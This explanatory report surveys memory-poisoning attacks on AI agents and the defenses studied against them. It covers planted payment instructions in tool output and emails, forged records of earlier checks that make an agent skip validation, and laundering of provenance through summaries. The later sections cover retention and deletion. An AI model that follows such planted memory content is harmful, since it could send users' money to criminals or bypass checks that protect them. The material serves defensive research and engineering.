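The Cisco team called the vulnerability MemoryTrap, according to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory poisoning among its top ten risks for AI agents. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) says the flaw was disclosed and fixed. Anthropic removed saved memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50, because the model had treated them as basic instructions there.

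That change makes a poisoned memory less powerful, but a malicious program can still edit the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats a computer's user and any program running under that user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is a common position in computer security, since a malicious program with that much access could do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. But even after the user finds and deletes the package, the agent may go on giving bad advice in every project until someone reads the memory files.

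## Keeping planted content out and limiting its effect

Planted text that reaches an agent's memory may affect one later task or dozens, depending partly on how the store works. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of text in each of five memory systems and tracked it through later sessions. Developers can limit the damage by checking information before the agent saves it, recording where each entry came from, and restricting what an entry can authorize.

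### One planted text in five memory systems

MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long, involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker's text, such as a request to transfer $10 to a particular account, appears once, at the end of a tool's output. After that, the user makes only ordinary requests. Each session starts with a fresh context window, so the text can influence later sessions only through memory.

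The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna. "Stored" is the percentage of sequences in which at least part of the text reached memory. The other columns give the percentage of later sessions in which the agent retrieved some of the text and the percentage in which it did what the attacker wanted. The last two columns come from sequences that mix the four kinds of task, the first without and the second with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

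| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, optimized text | Acted on, mixed tasks | Acted on, mixed tasks and long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

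Four of the systems stored nearly every planted text, so they differ mainly in what they return later. A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of the original session, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the full record behind it. Graphiti builds a graph and returns only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, it stored the planted text word for word but returned none of it. Mem0 lost the text in 39% of sequences, probably because it saves extracted facts instead of whole sessions.

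With optimized text, Graphiti had the lowest rate of harmful actions on all four models tested. This may be partly because it recalls less of everything. In the long-history test, it answered 70% of questions about the old conversations correctly, compared with 77% for A-MEM. The systems also ran with different search settings, so the results can't show the effect of any single design choice.

A second model optimized the text by repeatedly rewriting it in a practice environment, using a description of the memory system and reports of where each attempt had failed. The rewriting mostly made agents more likely to obey the text once they had retrieved it. For Letta, the share of retrievals that led to a harmful action rose from 24% to 64%.

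Letta keeps a small "core" memory that it loads in every session. Planted text that gets into core memory can last a long time. In the mixed tasks, the agent still acted on it in about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later. But when memory already held a long history, Letta retrieved the text in only 8% of sessions and never acted on it. A new, nearly empty memory may therefore be the easiest to poison.

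Low rates per session still add up across sessions. With Memora and a long history, the agent acted on the planted text in only 5% of sessions, but 45% of sequences contained at least one such session.

### How planted text spreads

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves a later entry that also contains the planted content. For example, if the assistant pays the criminal's account, it might record the session as "paid the supplier at the new account", and that entry then looks like a precedent.

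Among sessions that retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these later entries with ordinary text and 37% to 63% with optimized text, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entry could therefore leave the attack in place.

### Screening before a write

OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning, ASI06, is a common starting point for defenses. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), a guide from a company that sells memory software, lists screening before each write, separate stores for different users, checks for contradictions, and audits, purges and rollbacks after an attack. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, from a security vendor, adds provenance scores, gradual removal of unverified entries and human review when an agent recalls something risky. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that OWASP's guidance also calls for recording provenance with every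 write. Separate stores would not stop the supplier's email, but the other controls might.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested screening against politely worded emails and calendar invitations that plant false information. One email introduces a new colleague who handles records and asks the user to include her when sending contracts. They tried 16 such attacks on five memory systems with four models. Without a defense, about 98% of the planted texts reached memory.

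Their defense, AM-Sentry, offers three write policies. The loosest asks a language model only whether the information might be useful. The middle policy has the model score each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on four questions, then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

Here u is the entry's usefulness and r is its reliability. The type score t is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0 for a fact, and the origin score o runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The policy saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

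The supplier's line about the new bank account would probably pass. If the model rates it essential (u = 1) and moderately reliable (r = 0.5), then U = 0.8. The line is a fact, so t = 0 and V = 0 whoever sent it. Even if the model classified it as a workflow from an untrusted email (t = 0.7, o = 0.2), V would be 0.56 and the line would pass. The policy would reject it only if the model classified it as an instruction from an untrusted sender, which gives V = 0.8.

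Under the strictest policy, a model explicitly checks whether an entry could redirect messages, allow unauthorized actions or leak information, and rejects it if it seems too risky. The model also considers the entry's source, any contradictions and four other factors, while a second model checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This policy would be much more likely to block the new account number, but it might also block a genuine change.

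The strictest policy cut the share of planted texts reaching memory to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but it still admitted 77% with the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B. The middle policy was much weaker, admitting at least 71% on every memory system with GPT-5.4-mini.

Most agents became only slightly less useful. On A-MEM, scores for matching the correct answers fell by no more than about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL, an agent that learns from past tasks, seemed to lose more as the policies became stricter. The test used an invented work week of only 32 emails and calendar events, so it could easily miss rarer losses. The researchers did not test the defense against attackers who knew about it.

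Screening for malicious wording is less promising, as MPBench's results for detectors suggest. Torres and colleagues found that PromptArmor, run with a GPT model, caught 85% of their planted texts when the texts gave orders but only 6% when they were polite. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. The screening system blocked none of these statements, though it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. The false statements made up 1.2% of the store, but the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%.

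AM-Sentry did better partly because it checks what an entry could do as well as how it is worded. That helps with bank accounts and email recipients, where a mistake could do serious harm. It would help less with a false playlist count, which looks harmless and would probably do nothing worse than give a wrong answer to a user who asks how many playlists they have.

### Asking the user to confirm

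Under a narrower write policy, the agent could treat the user's own statements differently from everything it reads. It might save "I prefer morning meetings" at once, but save payment details from an email only after the user confirms them.

A contradiction check can help the assistant decide when to ask the user. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking new information for consistency before it changes the store, although the framework is only conceptual. The new account number conflicts with the one already in memory, so the assistant could show the user both numbers and say that the new one came from an email.

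The confirmation has to come through a channel that an attacker can't easily imitate. In the attack on Gemini, an ordinary "yes" was enough. A separate window that shows the exact entry and its source would be safer. Users would probably stop reading it if it appeared for every entry, so it makes sense to reserve it for information that could cause serious harm.

### Forged records of earlier checks

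An attacker might also convince the agent that something has already been checked. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, studied an attacker who can write to memory directly, for example through a compromised plugin. The attacker plants records claiming that another system has already validated some data, then adds more records that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The attack made an agent that imports health records skip validation in all 50 trials. It succeeded about half the time on agents that answer questions or shop online, perhaps because those agents could see competing evidence.

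The researchers' defense, SENTINEL, has five layers. Four of them check keywords, sources and known malicious patterns. The fifth, called the Reasoning Guard, looks for signs of a forged record:

- The record claims to be the agent's own reasoning but came from outside.
- It cites more earlier runs than memory contains.
- It repeats stock phrases such as "established pattern".
- It claims an implausibly perfect history.
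- It follows the format of a typical forgery.

SENTINEL scores each sign from 0 to 1, averages the five scores, and rejects a record if the average exceeds 0.5. It therefore rejects a forgery only if the forgery shows at least three of the signs. The defense cut the attack's success rate to 0% for health records and shopping and to 6% for question answering. It wrongly rejected none of 326 genuine records, which suggests that its true false-alarm rate on similar records is below about 1%.

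Nearly all of this protection came from the Reasoning Guard. Without it, the attack on health records succeeded every time, while removing any other layer made no difference. The source check failed because the attacker labeled the forged records as the agent's own. More seriously, SENTINEL gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the records to avoid them.

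The supplier's line would also pass the Reasoning Guard, because it contains no claim about the assistant's past work. The guard might catch a version that included one, such as "new account consistent with 15 prior verified payments", if the assistant had paid this supplier only three times.

### Provenance labels that survive summarizing

If the supplier's line gets into memory, the entry needs to show that it came from an email. Summaries often lose this information. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that when models summarized a set of office and banking tasks without being asked to track sources, they presented outside content as the user's own history or an established workflow at least 96% of the time. In another test, the prompts did ask for readable notes about sources, but attacks on two models still succeeded at least 97% of the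 time because nothing enforced the notes.

The researchers therefore have the software record the source, based on how the information arrived, in a field that the model can't change. Each claim in a summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority(source₁), …, authority(sourceₙ))

The ranking runs from unknown and external sources, through trusted tools and the user's history, to information the user has confirmed and system settings. In the summary "Future payments go to the new account. User prefers mornings", the first sentence would still be labeled external, while the second would be labeled as the user's history. Writing "confirmed by the user" in the email wouldn't change either label.

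The label also has to last beyond the session. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches it to the entry, whereas an earlier system, Fides, erases its labels at the end of each run. Even lasting labels can fail if they depend on tracing which entry came from which. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to make untrusted content look trustworthy. The agent can rewrite it as its own note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several copies that seem to agree.

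The table shows how often attacks caused a harmful action across eight models, in percent. "Disguised" is the average for the three methods.

| What the defense relies on | Direct attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84 | 68 |
| A score for how trustworthy the content looks | 0 | 68 |
| A record of what each entry derives from | 0 | 47 |
| Tracking within one session only | 84 | 68 |
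| A label fixed by the original source | 0 | 0 |

An attack through a trusted tool is perhaps the most realistic problem for the invoice assistant. The assistant might copy the new account number into the accounting system, then look it up there a month later. The number would then seem to come from the company's own records, although its only source is the email. To prevent this, software must give a tool's output the label of the least trusted information that went into it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attacks routed through a trusted tool succeeded every time without such tracking and never with it. The paper leaves the difficult work of building such tracking into real systems to later research.

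Missing labels are less dangerous than false ones. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source information, their system still blocked every attack, but the success rate of legitimate actions fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

### Quarantine and rollback

Quarantine means keeping a doubtful entry out of normal searches until someone has checked it. The assistant could quarantine the new account number, along with the date and the original email, and leave the old number in place. Next month's search would then return only the old account. If the change was genuine, the payment might bounce, but that is usually easier to fix than a payment to a criminal.

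An agent that keeps earlier versions of its memory can undo a write that quarantine missed. This matters for systems such as Mem0, whose delete operation could otherwise remove the correct account number when the false one arrives. The simplest rollback restores a snapshot of the whole store. But if the email arrived on March 3 and the user noticed the problem on April 10, restoring the March 2 snapshot would also erase more than five weeks of genuine entries.

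Provenance labels allow a more selective cleanup. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 planted entries that scored recovery procedures with

recovery = H(eradication, retained usefulness) × resistance to re-emergence

where H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either number is zero. Doing nothing therefore scores zero, as does wiping the store. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. It removed four of the five kinds of planted entry, all but the "entangled" ones. A set of content detectors from an OWASP project scored only 0.036, because it isn't designed to find plausible false facts.

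### Treating entries as claims

An agent can treat a retrieved entry as something a source once claimed, not as a command. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen has a model drop entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source. It also drops unverifiable claims from untrusted outsiders. The screen could drop the supplier's line either because it is an unverified claim or because it contradicts the account on file.

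This screen, combined with the strictest write policy, cut the share of attacks that changed an agent's behavior to under 12% for three of the models and 20% for Llama. The screen is most useful where the write policy is weak, as it was for Llama.

A stored claim should also include its source in the text the model reads: "An email on March 3 gave this account number. Nobody has confirmed it." The assistant could still misjudge the claim, so payments need a check that doesn't depend on its judgment.

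### Fresh authority for payments

Xu and colleagues add a gate between the agent and its tools. Before each action, ordinary software finds the memories that support it and compares their labels with the action's risk. Information from outside is enough for reading a page, but purchases, sent messages and password changes require information the user has confirmed. If the assistant tried to pay the new account, the gate would trace the account number to the email and stop the payment.

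In a test based on 3,680 web pages, a prompt filter let 61% of attacks through. A gate without provenance records stopped every attack but also every legitimate action. The full system stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action, partly because the test gave each legitimate action a recorded confirmation and gave no attack one. Another test added 20 distracting memories to each store. When the agent retrieved ten entries, only 79% of legitimate actions succeeded, because the search sometimes missed the confirmation. When it retrieved 20, 99% succeeded.

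Louck's system is stricter about what counts as confirmation. If the account number comes from an untrusted memory, either two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, must confirm it, or the user must give new approval for the payment. The approval works once, for one account and amount, so nobody can reuse it or change the account number afterward. Developers can require more sources, but then more legitimate payments need the user's approval.

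The system blocked every attack in 4,032 trials, including some by attackers who knew how it worked and wrote fake confirmations into their text. The agents completed 95.9% of their tasks, the same as without a defense. This is stronger evidence than SENTINEL's, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. But the trials assumed the labels were correct and didn't include an attacker who had taken over a trusted source.

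A gate also can't stop the user from approving a bad payment, so the approval request should show that the account is new and where its number came from. The gate doesn't apply to advice either. If a planted entry recommends a particular invoicing program, the assistant can repeat the recommendation without taking any action that needs approval.

### What provenance cannot settle

A label records where information came from, which is only a clue to whether the information is true. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a false account number, the label "from the supplier" will still be accurate. Users can also be wrong about their own affairs, and an untrusted email may contain a correct and useful fact.

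Karunanidhi's experiments show what can happen when a system relies too much on labels. The memory system ranks entries by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7 and outside content has 0. A planted entry therefore outranks a genuine one if its similarity advantage exceeds w_t × 0.7 / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. With the product's default weights, this margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted entries closely resembled the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so trust had almost no effect on the ranking. Changing the weights raised the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45, or about 0.54, which was enough to rank most of the planted entries below genuine ones.

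The table shows the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly with the trust term switched off and with the stronger weights.

| What the untrusted entries contain | No trust term | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only planted falsehoods | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| Mostly harmless text, plus planted falsehoods | 31.7 | 70.0 |
| The correct answers, with nothing planted | 85.8 | 4.2 |

In the last case, the ranking hid every entry that contained an answer. This case is extreme because all the useful evidence came from untrusted sources. The conditions behind the 70% result also favored the ranking, since none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer and hiding it removed distractions. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context untrusted entries can fill, while reserving some room for them, but has not tested this.

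For the invoice assistant, the best entry might be: "On March 3, an email from the supplier gave a new account number. Before using the new account, call the supplier on the phone number already on file." The old account stays in memory as the one to pay. If the supplier confirms the change, the user can approve the new account, and the assistant can save it with a note of who confirmed it and when.

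## How long to keep entries, and whether deletion works

A bank account number that the supplier has confirmed is useful only until the supplier changes banks again. Most entries similarly lose their value, but they can still leak or mislead the agent. An agent therefore needs rules for when to delete an entry, and software that can delete it. Deleting entries is harder than setting the rules, because copies often survive elsewhere in the system.

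### Four ways to end an entry's life

Developers can combine four methods:

- With fixed expiry, the agent sets an end date when it saves the entry. The note to send approvals to the deputy could expire on June 30.
- With decay, an entry's score falls while no task uses it, and the software deletes the entry once the score is low enough.
- With review on change, the agent checks an entry again when something it depends on changes, such as the colleague returning to work.
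- With deletion on request, the user or the person described in the entry asks for it to go.

Fixed expiry is easy to check, but someone has to guess the right date. Decay needs no guess, but it treats disuse as a sign of low value. A friend's peanut allergy may not come up for a year and still matter at the next dinner. Decay can also keep entries too long. If the software counts loading a memory file as using everything in it, entries in a file that loads every session will never expire. Review works only if the agent notices the change. A request works only if somebody knows the entry exists, and the colleague probably doesn't.

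An end date is a good backstop for sensitive entries because it works even if everybody forgets about them. The other methods can remove them sooner.

### When the risk outweighs the benefit

Suppose an entry about a project has an expected benefit of 0.10 on its first day, and this falls continuously at a rate of 5% a day as the project moves on. The expected harm from keeping the entry stays at 0.01 a day, in the same invented units. The entry should go when the two are equal:

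0.10 × e^(−0.05t) = 0.01

t = ln(10) / 0.05 ≈ 46 days

The total net value of keeping an entry for T days is

(b / k) × (1 − e^(−kT)) − hT

where b is the benefit on the first day, k is the rate of decay and h is the daily harm. For the project entry, this comes to 1.34 after 46 days. After a year it is −1.65, so an entry that was worth saving has done more harm than good.

The table applies the formula to two more entries. The preference for morning meetings has the same starting benefit and daily harm as the project fact, but its benefit falls by only 0.2% a day. The colleague's medical leave loses its benefit as fast as the project fact, but its daily harm is 0.05.

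| Entry | Best day to delete it | Net value after 14 days | After 46 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting preference | 1,151 | 1.24 | 3.93 | 22.25 |
| Project fact | 46 | 0.87 | 1.34 | −1.65 |
| Medical leave | 14 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −16.25 |

No single retention period suits all three entries. Deleting the preference after 14 days would lose most of its value, while keeping the health entry for a year would do a lot of harm.

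Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and real benefits rarely fall so smoothly. The note about the medical leave, for example, stops being useful the day the colleague comes back. The calculation is more helpful for setting a rule for each type of entry. An agent could review preferences once a year, delete project facts when the project closes, and delete health details when the task that needed them ends.

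### Forgetting to save space

Some memory systems delete entries to stay within a size limit. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six policies for choosing what to remove: the oldest entry, the least recently used, the one with the lowest priority after decay, a random one, a group of related entries (replaced with a summary), and a hybrid that applies several of these methods in stages. Across 300 simulated runs with five size limits, the hybrid scored highest, at about 0.911, on a measure combining coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost.

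The policies differed in usefulness and cost, but Lin and colleagues point out that the privacy scores did not differ significantly. This may be partly because the policies act only when the store is too full. A health entry in a half-empty store could stay forever unless it also has an end date. A policy that replaces old entries with a summary may also carry the sensitive detail into the summary.

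### Legal limits on retention

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organization may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of processing it requires. The law sets no fixed period, so the organization has to choose one and be able to justify it.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased when, for example, the organization no longer needs it, they withdraw the consent the organization relied on, or the organization had no lawful basis for using it. The organization must erase the data "without undue delay" and normally has a month to respond to the request. The right belongs to the person the data is about, so the colleague could use it without ever having had an account with the assistant. There are exceptions, including for data an organization needs for legal claims or must keep by law.

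The California Consumer Privacy Act sets similar rules for businesses above a certain size. A business must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides, and may not keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. It normally has 45 days to answer a deletion request. The right to delete is narrower than in the EU because it covers only information the business collected from the person making the request, so it might not help the colleague if the assistant learned about the leave from the user's calendar. California's regulations also let a business delay deletion from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it commercially.

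### What OpenAI's controls delete

Products give users several controls that sound alike but remove different things. The table shows how OpenAI described ChatGPT's main controls as of October 2026. Details about files come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and details about temporary chats come from its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What happens | What can remain |
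|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | OpenAI schedules it for deletion within 30 days | Memories saved from the chat, and files saved separately |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it | The original chat, and a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
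| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The information's original source |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past conversations that used the app's content |
| Uses a temporary chat without saving it | ChatGPT creates no memory from it | A copy of the chat for up to 30 days |

To remove one remembered fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other source that contains the fact. Turning memory off isn't enough, because if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats.

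Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT still revealed details 48 hours after they had deleted everything, but this was within OpenAI's stated 30-day limit for deletion. Repeating the test after 31 days would show more about whether deletion works. Developers who build on these companies' services may have to set their own retention limits, since transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agents stay until someone deletes them.

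### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a company's retention policy. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. In January 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused their request for "wholesale preservation" of ChatGPT's output logs (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). But on May 13, she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. This included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a legal right to have erased, according to the law firm Duane Morris's article *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

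According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

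The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) lifted that duty as of September 26, 2025, but required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI no longer had to keep data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that it would continue to preserve the outputs of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI describes the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025.

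OpenAI (2025) objected in December to separate orders to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The news organizations later asked the court to sanction the company, accusing it of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of November 2, 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial.

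In June 2025, a user who deleted a chat about a colleague's illness could not have known how long OpenAI would keep it. A court order to preserve data can override any promise to delete it, but such an order cannot apply to details the company never stored.

### Following one deletion

Suppose the colleague returns to work and asks the company to delete the assistant's record of the medical leave. The user first mentioned the leave in a chat, and the assistant saved an entry about it. By now there may be at least seven copies:

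| Copy | What an ordinary deletion may leave | What full removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Source chat | The user's sentence, from which the agent could save the entry again | Deleting the message or the chat |
| Entry | Its text in a history table or an unused part of the database file | Overwriting the text, or destroying the key that encrypts it |
| Embedding | The numbers, with a marker that tells searches to skip them | Rebuilding the index, or destroying the key |
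| Summary | The leave, in different words | Rewriting the summary without it |
| Procedure | The leave, as the reason for sending approvals to the deputy | Rewriting the step |
| Cache | A recent search result or draft | Clearing the cache |
| Backup | Everything that was in the store when the software made the backup | Waiting for the backup to expire, or destroying the key |

If someone restores an old backup, the entry comes back with it, so the company also needs a list of deletions to repeat.

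In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion in Mem0. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, including a door code, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about each secret and deleted the three they found. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files. Its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the vector store's database file also still contained the secrets.

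Vector indexes have a similar problem. Many link each embedding to its nearest neighbors, and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding would break some of the links, so the software usually just marks it as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into each of three systems and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, they could still read all 500 deleted embeddings from the index file, almost unchanged. The type of FAISS index they tested has no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's files directly, but the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests the software had added markers and removed nothing.

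Embedding inversion can turn these leftover embeddings back into text. From the deleted embeddings of 98 short biographies, the researchers recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive care notes, whose shorthand differs greatly from the text used to train the inversion software. An attacker needs access to the stored files or a backup, because ordinary searches don't return deleted entries.

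### Hiding an entry

A deletion marker stops an agent from retrieving an entry, which is enough if the only aim is to keep the agent from using it. Lin and colleagues describe a system called Reglos that deliberately works this way. When a user asks it to forget something, it adds a note called a tombstone and instructs the model not to use the withdrawn fact. Testers can check whether the fact affects later answers, but a good result doesn't show whether copies remain in summaries, embeddings or backups.

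Hiding an entry may not stop its influence. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which software blocked withdrawn company policies, but entries the agent had derived from those policies continued to affect its decisions.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured in *AfterDeleteBench* how much a summary can reveal after the original record is deleted. They gave agents invented secret codes, had software summarize the records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. Other agents went through the same steps but never received the code. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B revealed the code in roughly two-thirds of cases, while the agents that had never received it revealed none.

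The table shows the results, in percent, for one set of 200 codes. The write filter compares each new entry with a fingerprint of the deleted code and blocks the entry if they match. Deleting derived entries means removing every summary that used the deleted record and rebuilding it from the other records.

| What the software does | Code revealed when asked | Code saved to memory again | Code revealed in a later session |
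|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the source record | 73.5 | 73.5 | 51.0 |
| Deletes it and filters new writes | 73.5 | 0 | 68.0 |
| Deletes it and all derived entries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter prevented new copies but did not affect the existing summary. These summaries were the original records joined together, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary summary preserves a secret. Even without an exact copy, three models rebuilt a code in 62% to 99% of cases when memory held only its three parts, in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. Searching a store for the deleted text would not have found those records.

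### Asking an agent to forget

Many users will tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests in 50 long invented conversations. Some covered one fact, while others covered everything about a topic such as health, everything from a certain period, or a conclusion the agent could draw from other facts. A request counted as met only if the agent stopped revealing the information, even under trick questions, and still remembered unrelated facts. The researchers also ran each conversation without the request, so that a system couldn't pass by never having stored the information.

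None of the six memory systems passed more than 1.5% of requests with any of the three models tested, and most passed none. The test is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. But the systems also did badly on basic questions that tested whether they had forgotten the fact. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 succeeded on 8.5% of these questions and A-MEM on 33.0%.

Much of the failure comes from how these systems are designed. A simple retrieval system has no way to delete anything in response to a message, so it stores "forget my address" as one more entry. LangMem did delete things, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also lost facts nobody had asked it to forget and correctly answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts.

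Replacing a fact worked much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but trick questions usually revealed the old value. An assistant that has learned a supplier's new account could still have the old one, which is useful for undoing an attack but not for honoring a request to erase personal data.

A delete button that removes a particular entry is more reliable than a request in chat, because it doesn't depend on the model to work out what to delete. But it only works on entries the user can see.

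### Finding everything derived from an entry

To delete derived entries, software needs a record of which entries influenced which. Under the cautious rule Ameur and colleagues use, everything in the model's context when it writes an entry counts as a source of that entry, whether or not the model seems to have used it.

Their system, Linera, builds this rule into encryption. Each original message has its own key, and the key to a derived entry depends on the keys to all its sources:

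key(derived) = H(key(source₁), …, key(sourceₙ), own secret)

Nobody can compute the function H without all of its inputs. Once the system destroys the key to the message about the medical leave, it can no longer compute the key to any summary or procedure written while that message was in context. Those entries become unreadable, including any copies in backups, without the system having to find them.

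In the largest test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memory for ten long conversations with 71 planted secrets. The researchers deleted the messages containing the secrets, then tried to recover the secrets as an attacker with access to every file and all current keys. They recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when each entry had an independent key, because the model had copied secrets into other entries. With Linera they recovered none. A less cautious version of Linera, which counted only the three most similar items in the context as sources, revealed the topic of 13 secrets.

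The drawback is that the cautious rule deletes a lot. If an entry depends on f messages and users delete a random fraction p of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, an entry that depends on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one that depends on 100 has only a 37% chance. In the test, the model wrote summaries of whole sessions and read earlier summaries, so each entry depended on about 180 messages on average. Deleting 1% of messages then erased 73% of the entries. When the model instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, the same deletions erased only 3.8%.

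The system can also rewrite lost entries from the messages that remain. Losing 73% of entries cut the score for answering questions about the surviving messages from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, and rewriting brought it back to 27.9. The four-message version started higher, at 31.8. A developer who expects deletion requests therefore has good reason to write entries from small pieces of conversation, although these tests used only small models.

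Linera fails if an attacker obtained the keys before the deletion or if a backup contains them. Chakraborttii and colleagues, who propose a simpler encryption scheme, warn that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave the key recoverable in the file. No encryption scheme can erase a second message that repeats the same fact, or a copy that someone has already exported.

Deleting an entry also doesn't remove the information from the model's weights if a company has trained on the conversation. Changing the weights alone is not enough either. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), five of six models trained to forget information answered questions about it better when they had persistent memory.

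### When the record of sources is incomplete

Lin and colleagues ran small experiments on what happens when software deletes too much or has too little information. In the first, they used 24 small A-MEM stores and added five new entries after each deletion. Deleting only the source left the information to be forgotten in one store, and unrelated information was recoverable from 16. Deleting everything derived from the source removed the information from all 24 stores, but also removed all their original entries, so no unrelated information remained. Rebuilding the stores as if the agent had never seen the information worked best, since none of them contained it and unrelated information was recoverable from 22.

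Another experiment removed half of the records that showed where entries came from. The software missed 36.9% of derived entries when the gaps were random and 79.0% when the missing records formed one continuous stretch. A week-long logging failure would produce a continuous gap, so an average loss rate could understate the problem. Not all of the missed entries would reveal the deleted fact.

If the record of sources has a gap, the company can't be sure that it has deleted everything. It would be safer to rebuild all the summaries and procedures written during the gap than to delete only those with a known link to the source.

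### Erasure and evidence of an attack

Deleting everything derived from an entry can also destroy evidence. If a criminal planted the supplier's new account number, an investigator would want to see the email and find out when the assistant saved the number and which payments used it. Keeping complete copies of deleted entries would help, but it would also preserve personal data that people had asked the company to erase.

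A common compromise is to keep logs for a short period. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted memories for 30 days. But this can be too short. If the false number replaces the correct one on March 3 and the user notices on April 10, a 30-day log of the deleted entry would have disappeared on April 2.

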